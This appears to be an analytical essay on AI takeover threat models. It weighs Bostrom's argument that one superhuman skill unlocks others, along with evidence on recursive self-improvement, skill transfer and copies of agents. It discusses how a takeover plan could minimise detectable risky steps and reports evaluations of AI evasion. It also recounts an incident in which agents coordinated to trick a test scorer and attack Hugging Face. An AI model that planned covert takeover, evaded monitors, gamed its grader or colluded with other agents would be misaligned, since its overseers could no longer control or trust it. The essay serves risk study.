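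METR finds it reassuring that OpenAI noticed such behaviour, since more dangerous tendencies would probably have shown up too. It would worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to hide it. Training that corrects each clumsy attempt could in effect give an AI several tries at a secret plan, when it would otherwise get only one.

A takeover plan would include some steps the AI could retry after a mistake and others it could not. An AI can design a weapon, write software or analyse stolen files on computers it controls, and redo the work until it is right. Lying to its developer, moving stolen money and approaching a general all involve people who may notice a mistake and remember it. In Bostrom's scenario, the AI could retry most of the secret preparation but almost none of the open attack.

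The number of risky steps therefore matters more than the length of the plan. Suppose a plan had a million private steps and 20 risky ones, and each risky step had a 2 per cent chance of disaster. If checking caught and fixed every error in the private steps, the plan would succeed about two times in three. A good planner would look for a route with few risky steps.

Some risks aren't limited to a few moments, however. An AI pretending to be friendly has to keep pretending in every conversation and test while it prepares. More time lets it rehearse and check its work, but also gives its developer more chances to catch it.

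There is little evidence on how often current systems make fatal errors, because the agents in METR's tests can usually fail without consequences. The closest measurement is probably Irregular's set of evasion tasks, on which Astra scored 52 per cent. If Astra had to pass ten such tasks in a row, it would succeed about once in 700 attempts. An AI would presumably choose easier moments to take its risks, but it can't choose all of them, because its developer decides when to test it.

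## Would superhuman skill in one domain unlock the rest?

An AI that was bad at one step of its plan, such as avoiding detection, might be able to improve before it had to act. Bostrom thinks an AI with one superpower could often use it to gain the others. If he is right, an AI's greatest strength matters much more than its weaknesses, and a test that found it was not dangerously persuasive would be poor evidence of how persuasive it could be a year later.

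### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom distinguishes what a system can do now, its direct reach, from what it could do after developing new skills and tools, its indirect reach. His argument in chapter 6 of *Superintelligence* has roughly five steps:

1. An AI that lacks an intellectual skill could gain it if somebody did the right AI research.
2. An AI with the intelligence amplification superpower could do that research itself, and each improvement would make it a better researcher.
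3. It could therefore acquire all the other superpowers.
4. An AI with a different superpower might get people to do the research instead. For example, one with superhuman strategy could manoeuvre itself into being the system that programmers chose to improve.
5. An AI that starts with one superpower, or a few, could therefore end up with all six if nobody stops it first.

The condition in step 5 matters because Bostrom makes his general claim about a system with no competitors and unlimited time to develop. A real AI would have competitors and a developer who could retrain it, so how quickly it could convert one skill into others matters as much as whether it could.

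Bostrom argues against the idea that a superintelligent machine would resemble a clever nerd, good at calculation but hopeless with people. He accepts that an early AI might fit this description, because improving AI systems depends on mathematics, programming and engineering. But an AI good enough at those skills could then develop empathy and political judgement.

He also doubts that an AI would have only one superpower for long, since building a machine with any of the six seems about as hard as building a generally intelligent one. A brilliant engineering AI might have to interpret vague requests, deal with unexpected faults and obtain materials, which would require broad ability. He allows for exceptions, such as a system that designed superb molecular machines and could do nothing else. Current models look more like the exceptions, since some can take over a simulated network but lose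 money running a shop. But none comes close to a superpower by his standard, so they don't refute his view.

### Routes from one skill to another

One participant in *Superintelligence 8* agreed that intelligence amplification seemed the most important superpower, but disagreed that it was the only one that would be enough. An AI with superhuman social manipulation could get human researchers to improve it. An AI with ordinary social skills and a lot of money, which it could get by hacking or running businesses, could probably do the same. Technology research would also bring in money, given a basic ability to navigate the economy. The participant thought ordinary human strategic skill would be enough for all of these routes.

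The table sets out these routes along with Bostrom's. The inputs and delays are rough judgements, since nobody has measured them.

| Starting skill | Route to the other skills | What the AI would need | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | steal money, buy computing power, pay for AI research | a way to spend stolen money without attracting attention | laundering the money and obtaining chips |
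| Persuasion | win over AI researchers, who then improve it | researchers with access to its weights and many chips | people doing research at human speed |
| Making money | hire researchers and buy computing power | a legal owner and staff | building up capital and hiring |
| Technology research | sell inventions, then spend the money as above | a laboratory, a manufacturer and a company to own the rights | testing and production |
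| Strategy | become the system that its developer chooses to improve | a developer that trusts it | one or more rounds of training |
| AI research | train itself in whatever it lacks | chips, data and a way to score each skill | disputed |

An AI with one superhuman skill can gain the others only through AI research, done by itself or by its human helpers. Skill in other domains can only provide the people, money and chips for that research. If AI research can't produce a skill such as political judgement, the AI couldn't acquire it even with a trillion dollars, although it could still hire people who have it.

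Some routes to broader skill also require part of that skill in advance. Another participant in the reading group worried that an AI that traded shares could make trillions of dollars and spend them on research into more general AI. Someone replied that the world would close its stock markets before it let one trader become so dominant. Another pointed out that, beyond several billion dollars, a hedge fund's AI would have to buy companies and run them, which would require skill in management as well as trading.

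An AI that redesigned itself might also lose what it had learned and have to relearn it. One participant suggested that it would make sense for such an AI to learn only the skills needed for AI research until its design was settled. Learning everything else afterwards might take long enough for a rival project to catch up.

### How much AI research do AIs already do?

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains that the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records and internal messages for July. Claude investigated how staff had done each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the AI's share of the work from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). In August, Claude "led" about 26 per cent of the work, meaning it did most of a task from a high-level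 request while a person supervised. In February the figure was under 1 per cent. Claude at least collaborated with people on over 90 per cent of the work, but did none of it entirely alone.

Claude was in effect grading its own work, and Anthropic chose both the tasks and how to apply the scale. The sudden rise may also overstate the change in ability. If much of the work was just below the threshold for "leading" in February, a modest improvement could have moved a large share of it above the threshold at once. The index also measures how much of the work Claude leads, not how fast the models improve. Even if Claude led 90 per cent of the tasks, the supervising researchers could determine the speed of improvement if they still choose which experiments to run.

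OpenAI also announced that month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It uses the term for a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the research priorities.

AIs seem to be better at some parts of research than others. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems, but solve few complex debugging problems. It also cites a study of four attempts at autonomous research by AI, which found weaknesses in both judgement and execution. Judgement may be improving, though. When Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers, models released in 2025 did better half the time, and Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of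 the time in April 2026.

The most independent evidence comes from METR, which Anthropic allowed to examine internal data and interview staff. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR found in November that Anthropic was developing its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, had reported no sustained twofold acceleration. The two findings may be compatible, depending on which periods they compare and how much of the extra speed came from AI rather than from more staff and chips. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say exactly how much. He added that METR thinks AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model, but that development could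 accelerate further by default. Anthropic redacted much of METR's report, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

Jack Clark, another co-founder, used to expect AI systems to be able to build their own successors by the end of 2028. He now thinks 2027 is more likely, according to *Inteligența artificială își face urmași* (Vlădescu, 2026).

### Is the feedback loop strong enough?

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good claimed that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues reply that this doesn't follow, because each improvement might make the next one harder to find. They ask under what conditions progress would keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and the supply of chips stopped growing.

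In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to the effort going into research, which produces better algorithms. The acceleration sustains itself if

r × e × c > 1

where r is the return to research, e is the proportional gain in research effort from one more unit of AI capability, and c is the gain in capability from better algorithms. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that Epoch AI compiles from many tests.

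Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have each roughly tripled every year. They set c at 6.5, so making algorithms about 2.7 times as efficient raises the score by 6.5 points. Each extra point must then raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

The actual gain seems to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, a little over half of what the loop needs. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A twofold gain, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, would be about 4 per cent per point.

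Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, but the result is sensitive to r. One estimate they cite has algorithms improving tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still tripled, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent figure. Another estimate, for small models, has algorithms improving only 1.5-fold a year, which would raise the threshold to about 42 per cent. Research effort may also have grown much faster than threefold recently. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing spent on coding agents rose 100-fold in six months, which would lower r. The calculation is therefore weak evidence that the threshold is still ahead, and they expect e to keep rising.

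A loop below the threshold would still speed up progress, but the effect would fade without more people and chips. Experiments at AI companies use enormous amounts of computing power, and they took about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. Some better algorithms also help only large models, so progress could stall if the supply of chips stopped growing. An escaped AI running on hijacked machines would have far fewer chips than its developer, so it would probably improve faster if it stayed and helped with the developer's research.

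Even a loop above the threshold might not produce all of Bostrom's superpowers. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which affect the wider economy. The loop needs only the narrow kind. They think self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in the near term in programming, mathematics and other easily checked work than across all skills.

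Progress could also come in spurts within AI research itself. If AI made only the easily checked parts of training more efficient, the other parts would soon use most of the computing power, and further progress would depend on improving them.

### Skills that need practice

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, makes the most direct objection to step 3 of Bostrom's argument. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Reed expects AIs improving themselves inside a data centre to score higher and higher on tests of, say, political skill without becoming much better at politics.

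Reed argues that AIs mostly become good at what they have practised, and that AI companies lack the material to practise most things. Programming is an exception because programs are text, and the internet is full of them. For most other work, the internet has descriptions and advice but no record of anyone doing the job. Claude can write persuasively about strategy in the board game Dominion, for example, but he doesn't rate it highly as a player. He compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games.

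Reed also points to how companies now add skills to their models. Much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning in custom environments, each a set of tasks with a way to score them. Mechanize, a company that builds these environments, describes an engineer spending a week on one to fix a single observed failure in a leading model. If every new skill needs environments built for it, faster AI research would not deliver all the skills at once.

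Scoring an AI's work is also difficult. According to Reed, the people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the AI-written fixes that automatic graders approve on SWE-bench, a widely used programming test. Programming is relatively easy to check, whereas an AI trying to make its successor better at winning elections would have no reliable way to tell whether it had succeeded.

The objection applies to some skills in Bostrom's list more than others. By Reed's own account, AIs learn best when a task consists of text or code, which covers hacking, much of AI research, and persuasion in online conversations. AIs have already beaten elite debaters at online persuasion. His argument applies most strongly to long-term strategy, running organisations, building coalitions and developing physical technology. Physical technology also has to wait for experiments.

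### Getting the missing data

One reply is that AIs could learn from much less data. People can learn to run a shop after a few mistakes, so some way of learning quickly from experience must exist, and AI researchers might find it. An AI could then leave the data centre with few practical skills and learn them as it went. Cunningham and colleagues similarly suggest that a narrow system might discover a learning method that quickly extended progress to other domains.

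Reed answers that more efficient learning can't help when the relevant data doesn't exist. He also doubts that researchers in a data centre could tell which learning method was best without a wide range of real problems to test it on. His answer seems too strong. A learner can get something from descriptions of a job, as people do when they read about a trade before entering it, and researchers could test learning methods on unfamiliar games or software. But a method that worked there might not work for learning to deal with a cabinet of ministers.

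Simulation is another possibility, and AIs might help to build the training environments, since that is largely programming. A thousand copies could build in a week what would take one engineer a thousand weeks. But someone would still have to know how to judge success. Reed argues that for many tasks this information doesn't exist until real people make choices, such as how much to pay for a new product when it is offered to them.

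The remaining option is to buy the data. Reed concedes that an AI company could build its own factories and pay workers to wear cameras and motion sensors. He thinks this would be slow and expensive, but the cost and speed depend on the skill:

- Persuasion: the researchers who trained a model to choose persuasive replies used about 56,000 conversations. At £2.80 each, the price of a conversation in the later experiments, these would cost about £160,000, and each takes only minutes.
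- Running a shop: Luna's shop lost just under $40,000 in five months. A company could run 1,000 such shops for under $40 million, a small sum for a leading AI developer.
- Handling a trade dispute: only governments have these, and each may take three years.

An AI can pay for many attempts at once, but it also has to learn from one round before it starts the next. Ten rounds of conversations might take a day, ten rounds of running shops would take about four years, and ten rounds of trade disputes would take 30 years. An AI could skip some rounds if it learned more from each than a person does, but nobody knows how many.

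Selling AI services would provide much of the data without extra spending, if customers agreed to share it. Reed therefore expects AIs to gain broad skills gradually, through use in the economy, rather than in a burst inside a data centre. This would make a takeover harder than in Bostrom's scenario, in which the AI gains its missing superpowers before anyone outside can respond. Competitors would also be learning from their own customers, and governments would have years to notice. Governments might not be alarmed, however, because a company would promote its model's yearly improvement as a manager as a reason to buy it.

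## Does skill in one domain carry over to others in a trained neural network?

An AI would need far less practice if the skills it already had also improved the ones it lacked. Learning to program might make it a better hacker, for example, and learning to win games might make it a better negotiator. It helps to separate three claims, because people often offer evidence for one of them in support of another:

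- Correlation: models that score well in one domain tend to score well in others.
- Transfer: training a model in one domain makes that same model better in another.
- Superhuman transfer: a model that becomes superhuman in one domain becomes superhuman in another as a result.

If superhuman transfer happened, an AI could gain Bostrom's superpowers without anyone doing the research to add them.

Correlated scores across domains don't show that skill transfers between them. Taller children know more words because they tend to be older, not because height helps them learn. Similarly, developers keep releasing larger models trained on more data, and these do better at nearly everything, so scores in mathematics and law would rise together even if practising mathematics did nothing for law.

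### How closely do scores move together?

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from 41 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number per model. Few models have taken every test, so Epoch AI, a research organisation, works out which tests are harder by comparing models that took several of them. It then fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark. In its simplest form, this is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

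where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores rise. With invented values of 150 for D and 0.2 for a, a model rated 140 should score about 12 per cent, one rated 150 should score 50 per cent, and one rated 160 should score 88 per cent.

One point on the index may not mean the same gain in skill everywhere on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* explains that the size of each point depends on the assumptions of the model behind the index, as with IQ. Cunningham and colleagues treat every point as equal, which adds to the uncertainty in their estimate of whether AI research can accelerate itself.

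The index is based on the assumption that a single number is enough to summarize each model's skills. Principal-component analysis can test this. It finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for as much of the variation among models as possible, then a second that accounts for as much of the rest as possible, and so on. With five benchmarks, the first component would account for all of the variation if they all measured one skill perfectly, but only about a fifth if they measured five unrelated skills.

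Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied this method to the index's data, which then covered 39 benchmarks. The first component accounted for about half of the variation and gave positive weight to every benchmark listed. The second, which was barely distinguishable from noise, gave positive weight to agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, and negative weight to vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, and the lowest was GPT-5. Epoch AI takes this as slight evidence that Anthropic's work on agentic coding did not make its models exceptional at mathematics.

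Analyses with fewer benchmarks find a stronger common factor. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor accounts for 75 per cent of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), the figure is 90 per cent for 19 models on five benchmarks. For people taking mental tests, it is usually 40 to 60 per cent, so models' scores on these benchmarks seem more closely correlated than people's scores on mental tests.

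Much of the correlation between benchmark scores comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark. Krakauer therefore removed the estimated effect of release date from each score, to test whether a model that is good at mathematics for its age is also good at programming for its age. The common factor still accounted for 77 per cent of the remaining variation. But some companies spend much more than others at any given time, which could put their models ahead on everything.

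Krakauer also found that the common factor weakened over time. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92 per cent of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80 per cent among those from the next six months, and 64 per cent among later models, which include those trained to reason at length. The last figure is based on only four models. If the decline is real, it fits the suggestion in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) that reinforcement learning on easily checked tasks may make models more uneven.

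After Krakauer removed the common factor, most of the remaining correlations between tests were negative. This is weak evidence that models gain one skill at the expense of another, because when all the tests contribute about equally to the common factor, what remains must cancel out almost exactly. For five tests, that makes the average correlation about −0.25, close to the −0.24 Krakauer found.

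### Is the common factor just size?

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed the performance of 4,395 models on 19 kinds of question from a single benchmark. The standard method produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72 per cent of the variation that the factors explained. Model size, measured by the number of adjustable values, explained about 47 per cent of the differences between models on this factor. Kearns concludes that the factor is mainly a stand-in for size.

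When Kearns built size into the analysis from the start, the dominant factor split into three:

- simple counting and parsing, which improved first as models grew
- reasoning and intuition, such as recognising sarcasm
- keeping track of a situation over several steps, which appeared mostly in the largest models

On this account, models gain separate skills at different sizes as they grow, and none of these skills needs to cause the others. I think this is plausible, but Kearns hasn't established it. The new analysis predicted unseen results somewhat better than a rival method, but the difference was not statistically significant. Model size also explains only about half of the dominant factor, although training data quality might explain much of the rest.

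Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs every task, so developers who raise it improve the model at all of them. In the "contingent" world, skills are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers pay to improve each one. Heavy spending on specialised training tasks suggests the contingent world, though developers might buy those tasks even if skills carried over well. Distinguishing the two requires training a model on one thing and testing it on another.

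### Training on mathematics, testing on everything else

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran such an experiment in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*. They took Qwen3-14B-Base, a medium-sized model that had been through pretraining but little else, and trained copies of it only on mathematics problems. One copy learned by reinforcement, receiving a reward when its final answer was correct. Another learned to imitate a stronger model's written solutions to the same problems. The table gives the percentage each scored on a selection of tests.

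| Test | Before | After reinforcement | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Planning puzzles | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Medical questions | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |

Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement on mathematics improved every other skill they tested, though some by very little. Imitation improved mathematics nearly as much but damaged programming and made the model much worse at following instructions. Reinforcement mainly changed the model's use of logical words such as "but" and "so", whereas imitation changed its use of many words unrelated to the task. Reinforcement seems to have adjusted how the model worked through problems and left the rest of its knowledge mostly intact.

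The transfer index is the average proportional gain on other tasks divided by the average proportional gain on mathematics. For other kinds of reasoning, the reinforcement copy's index was about 80 per cent. Most of this comes from the planning puzzles, where a very low starting score allowed a sixfold rise. Without those puzzles, the index calculated from the published scores is about 15 per cent.

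The experiment is good evidence that transfer occurs, but it probably overstates the effect because it started with a model fresh from pretraining. Such a model tends to continue a text instead of answering the question, so almost any training that teaches it to reason towards an answer could raise many scores at once. A model that already reasons this way would gain less. Huan and colleagues also examined more than 20 existing reasoning models, and most of those that had become good at mathematics had not transferred those gains to other domains.

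### Training on games

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models by having them play noughts and crosses, a simplified poker with very few cards, and a basic negotiation game against copies of themselves. The games contained no mathematics problems, and the models were rewarded only for winning. Liu and colleagues then tested the models on eight benchmarks, six of them mathematical.

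| Starting model | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, pretraining only | 34.0 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, pretraining only | 39.5 | 49.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, already trained to follow instructions | 23.9 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B, already trained to reason | 60.4 | 61.8 |

The models that had only been pretrained gained about ten points, while those with further training gained two or less. Most of the transfer therefore seems to be a one-time benefit of first learning to reason things through. Simplified poker alone raised the smallest model's average to 43.4, nearly as much as all three games together did.

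Liu and colleagues used another model to look for reasoning habits in the games and the mathematics solutions. Case-by-case reasoning appeared in 72 per cent of late games and 71 per cent of solutions. Calculating expected values, which poker rewards, appeared in 78 per cent of games but only 28 per cent of solutions. General habits seem to carry over better than specialised ones.

They also report that each game taught skills useful in similar new games. In contests among the three specialists, the poker player won 92 per cent of its matches at an unfamiliar dice game, and the negotiator won 1 per cent. But all three won about 98 per cent of their dice games against an outside model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the negotiator could play it too. Across six games against Gemini, an ordinary instruction-trained model averaged 57.6 per cent, close to the 59.5 per cent of the model that had practised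 on three of them.

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program from 2017, also learned by playing itself, but its skill in one game did not carry over to others. The same learning method produced superhuman play in chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, with a separate network trained for each game. The chess network could not play Go or answer a question about geometry.

Unlike AlphaZero, the Qwen models had read an enormous quantity of text before they played any games. Noughts and crosses contains no geometry, so their gains in mathematics must have come from better use of what pretraining had already taught them. If so, training in one domain can improve performance in another when the network already has the relevant knowledge but uses it badly. Going by Reed's account of what the internet contains, hacking meets this condition better than managing a coalition of governments does.

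### Can narrow training change a model broadly?

Narrow training can have broad effects on behaviour. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user. The model then gave malicious answers to some questions unrelated to code, for example saying that AIs should enslave humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. The effect largely disappeared when the training examples included an innocent reason for the flaws, such as a class on computer security.

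The model's behaviour changed because of the apparent intention behind the flawed code, not because of any programming skill it had learned. It had presumably read many villains' speeches in pretraining, and the new training made it more likely to talk like a villain. That would not make it better at carrying out a villain's plans. Emergent misalignment therefore shows that training in one domain can change a network's behaviour in others, but it is weak evidence that practice in one domain could produce competence in another.

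### Where did Mythos Preview's hacking skill come from?

Claude Mythos Preview is an important test of transfer between skills that matter for takeover. When Anthropic announced it in April 2026, the company said it had not explicitly trained the model to hack, and called its hacking abilities "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". If this is right, a developer could not prevent a model from learning to hack just by leaving hacking out of the training plan.

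The model's results on AISI's cyber ranges leave little doubt that the skill is real. Two years earlier, according to AISI, the best models could barely complete beginners' tasks. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Anthropic's own account, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say they were most worried by the model's ability to turn flaws into parts of an attack and combine these into a complete one.

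Claude Mythos Preview's other skills also improved. Anthropic's system card reports a "striking leap" over Claude Opus 4.6 on many benchmarks. The score on a leading programming test rose from 80.8 to 93.9 per cent, and the score on the 2026 United States mathematical olympiad rose from 42.3 to 97.6 per cent (Bennett 2026, *Claude Mythos Preview*). General improvement would produce this pattern, but so would separate work on each skill.

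*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* claims that Anthropic did not train the model on security-related tasks, which is stronger than Anthropic's own claim and doesn't follow from its wording. A model can practise finding and repairing security flaws as part of ordinary programming, even if no one set out to teach it hacking. Pretraining text also includes published reports of flaws and explanations of how attackers used them.

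In *From Code Completion to Zero-Day Hunter*, a machine-learning researcher suggests a more specific route from coding skill to hacking skill. Training rewards a model when its code passes a test, and sometimes the easiest way to pass is to find and break an assumption the test's designers made, which is also a good description of hacking. The researcher believes Anthropic gave Mythos Preview an unprecedented amount of such training, but calls this informed speculation and says the company has not confirmed how it trained the model.

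AISI's results cannot show whether hacking skill carried over from other domains, because they measure what the finished model can do, not how it learned to do it. Training two otherwise identical models, one with all security material removed from its data, and comparing their hacking would settle the question. Only a leading developer could afford this at full scale, and it would be hard to decide what counts as security material. Anthropic also has an interest in finding that the skill carried over, since few companies would want to say they deliberately built a hacking tool.

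Even so, its explanation seems likely to be mostly right. Finding a flaw in a program means working out what the code does in situations its author never considered, which is also much of the work of fixing it. Anthropic points out that the same improvements make a model better at both fixing and exploiting flaws. Carry-over from coding to hacking is therefore easy to believe, but it is weak evidence of carry-over to skills that overlap much less with coding.

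### Which skills could bring others with them?

No experiment has directly tested whether superhuman skill in one domain carries over to others. Huan and Liu's models were small and far from superhuman at anything, and AlphaZero could not attempt other tasks. The best evidence comes from comparing one strong model's results in different domains. GPT-6 Astra solved AISI's hardest cyber range in every run that finished, yet in a simulated vending business it earned about a quarter of what Andon Labs thinks a strong human strategy could make. Its hacking skill may have improved its business skill, but not to the level of a capable person.

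The table below rates the evidence for transfer between skills that an AI might need for a takeover.

| From | To | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Hacking | Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview, and a large overlap between the tasks | fairly strong, but outsiders have not verified it |
| Programming | AI research | much AI research is programming, though models lag at complex debugging | strong for writing code, weak for choosing what to study |
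| Mathematics | Science questions and planning puzzles | Huan and colleagues' controlled experiment | moderate, in small models |
| Hacking | Avoiding detection | in Irregular's tests, Astra was far better than GPT-5.6 Sol at hacking but hardly better at evasion | weak, and one comparison points against it |
| Simple games | Negotiation | Liu and colleagues' specialists did slightly better at games like their own | weak |
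| Programming | Persuasion | no direct test, and training on conversations raised persuasiveness more than a tenfold increase in computing power did | weak |
| Programming | Political strategy | no direct test | very weak |

The row on avoiding detection matters most for an AI that has to prepare in secret. A large gain in hacking came with almost no gain in evasion, although the two skills seem closely related. This is only a hint, because Irregular's two sets of tasks may differ in difficulty, or the evasion tasks may respond more slowly to improvement. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a model's gains will spread even to the skills closest to its strengths.

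The argument that skills would transfer to political strategy is mostly an analogy with pretraining, in which learning to predict text brought many skills at once. Reed replies that this no longer holds for later training. He quotes the researcher Zhengdong Wang, who says larger models used to bring bundles of capabilities but "now we put in the work to unlock each one". Reed also notes that a model can outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam without coming close to practising law.

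Skill at programming might still help a little with strategy, since both require breaking a large goal into parts and noticing when a step has failed. Nobody has a good test of political strategy, so we might not know if coding skill were making models better at it.

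## Can an unevenly capable AI work around its gaps?

If skill in one domain doesn't reliably spread to others, an AI that wanted power would probably have to pursue it while still bad at something important. People get help with things they do badly, as when a restaurant owner who can't cook hires a chef. An AI could look for help from copies of itself, software tools, people and other AI systems.

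### Hundreds of millions of copies

Karnofsky thinks that AIs with only human-level skill could defeat humanity, because there could be so many of them. His calculation uses the researcher Ajeya Cotra's estimates of the computing that the first AI able to do any remote job would need. If it arrived around 2036, training it might take 10^30 calculations, and running one copy might take 10^14 calculations a second. The training computers could therefore provide

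10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds of work, or about 300 million years

for the cost of one more training run. That would keep about 300 million copies working for a year, over 100 times as many as there are people in the US armed forces and reserves. Karnofsky expects companies to create most of these copies themselves, because they would be profitable. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers.

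The number is so large because developers have usually improved their models by increasing both size and training data. Doubling both means that training takes about four times as much computation, but running a copy takes only twice as much. The computers that trained the model can then run twice as many copies.

A newer approach reduces the number of copies a developer can run, according to *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought. Models often give better answers if they compute for longer on each task, but a developer that needs 100 times as much computing per task to reach human level can run only 1 per cent as many copies. Karnofsky's 300 million copies would become 3 million, still slightly more than the number of people in the US armed forces. OpenAI has demonstrated a model that uses 10,000 times as much computing as its smallest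 reasoning model, and an increase of that size would leave 30,000 copies. Each copy would also cost more to run, at first perhaps more than a human worker, so the copies might not earn enough to pay for new ones.

Karnofsky's argument also assumes that every copy has roughly the full range of human skills. With that range, many copies can make up for a lack of superhuman ability, but adding copies doesn't supply a skill they all lack. If no copy could run a shop, a million copies could still try many approaches and keep what worked, as long as mistakes did little harm and success was easy to recognise. Where success was hard to recognise, they would tend to make the same mistakes. The AI chief executive of Anthropic's shop, for example, had many of the same blind spots as the AI shopkeeper.

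### What 1,200 agents did together

Copies also have to coordinate, and the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best evidence on whether they can. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a hacking test and meant each to work alone. Many received tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way. Some of these agents, while looking for ways to cheat, discovered that they could leave messages for one another.

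Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what happened next in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, using records they studied at OpenAI over six days. Wijk and Cotra, whose estimates Karnofsky used, work at METR. About 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, sending over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the attackers were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

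The agents organised themselves quickly. One handed out about a tenth of the assignments on the board while it was active, and the recipients often passed on parts of the work. Agents claimed ownership of shared resources, called halts, and let one another veto risky steps. After one agent accidentally posted in another's name, some began signing their messages cryptographically. Some agents also ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks, because the results would help the others. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with much more time.

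Most of the agents were trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them. The agents were not trying to gain power. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer. This interest was the main motive for about 60 per cent, while about 30 per cent were mainly looking for solutions to their tasks or other agents' records. An AI model classified these motives, and the investigators did not have time to check its work closely.

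The agents had misunderstood the scorer. From reading a paper about the test, they concluded that the scorer would examine how they had obtained each answer and reject any they had got by cheating. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, it made no such check. The agents had worked out how to produce correct answers within hours of setting up the board, and could have submitted them for a perfect score. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days trying to defeat the supposed check. More copies could have corrected a random mistake, but nearly all of these agents seem to have interpreted the paper in the same way.

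Their coordination was also far from perfect. They duplicated work and sometimes came into conflict, and one agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto a risky step before going ahead. They also left 70,000 messages that investigators could read, which a group plotting a takeover would have to avoid. But monitoring only helps if somebody acts on it in time. OpenAI had erased an earlier message board on 6 July while fixing a security problem, and by 8 July the agents in the next round of tests had started another.

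### Tools that fill in for missing abilities

A harness is the software around a model that controls what the model sees, what it can do, and what it remembers between steps. Changing only the harness can greatly change the result.

ARC-AGI-3 is a test of simple, unfamiliar games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting. People can solve all of the games. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports Astra's scores with two harnesses. The standard one lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other also uses OpenAI features that preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compress long conversations.

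| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| None | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 |

Astra did much better with OpenAI's features and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a similar effect on GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the standard harness.

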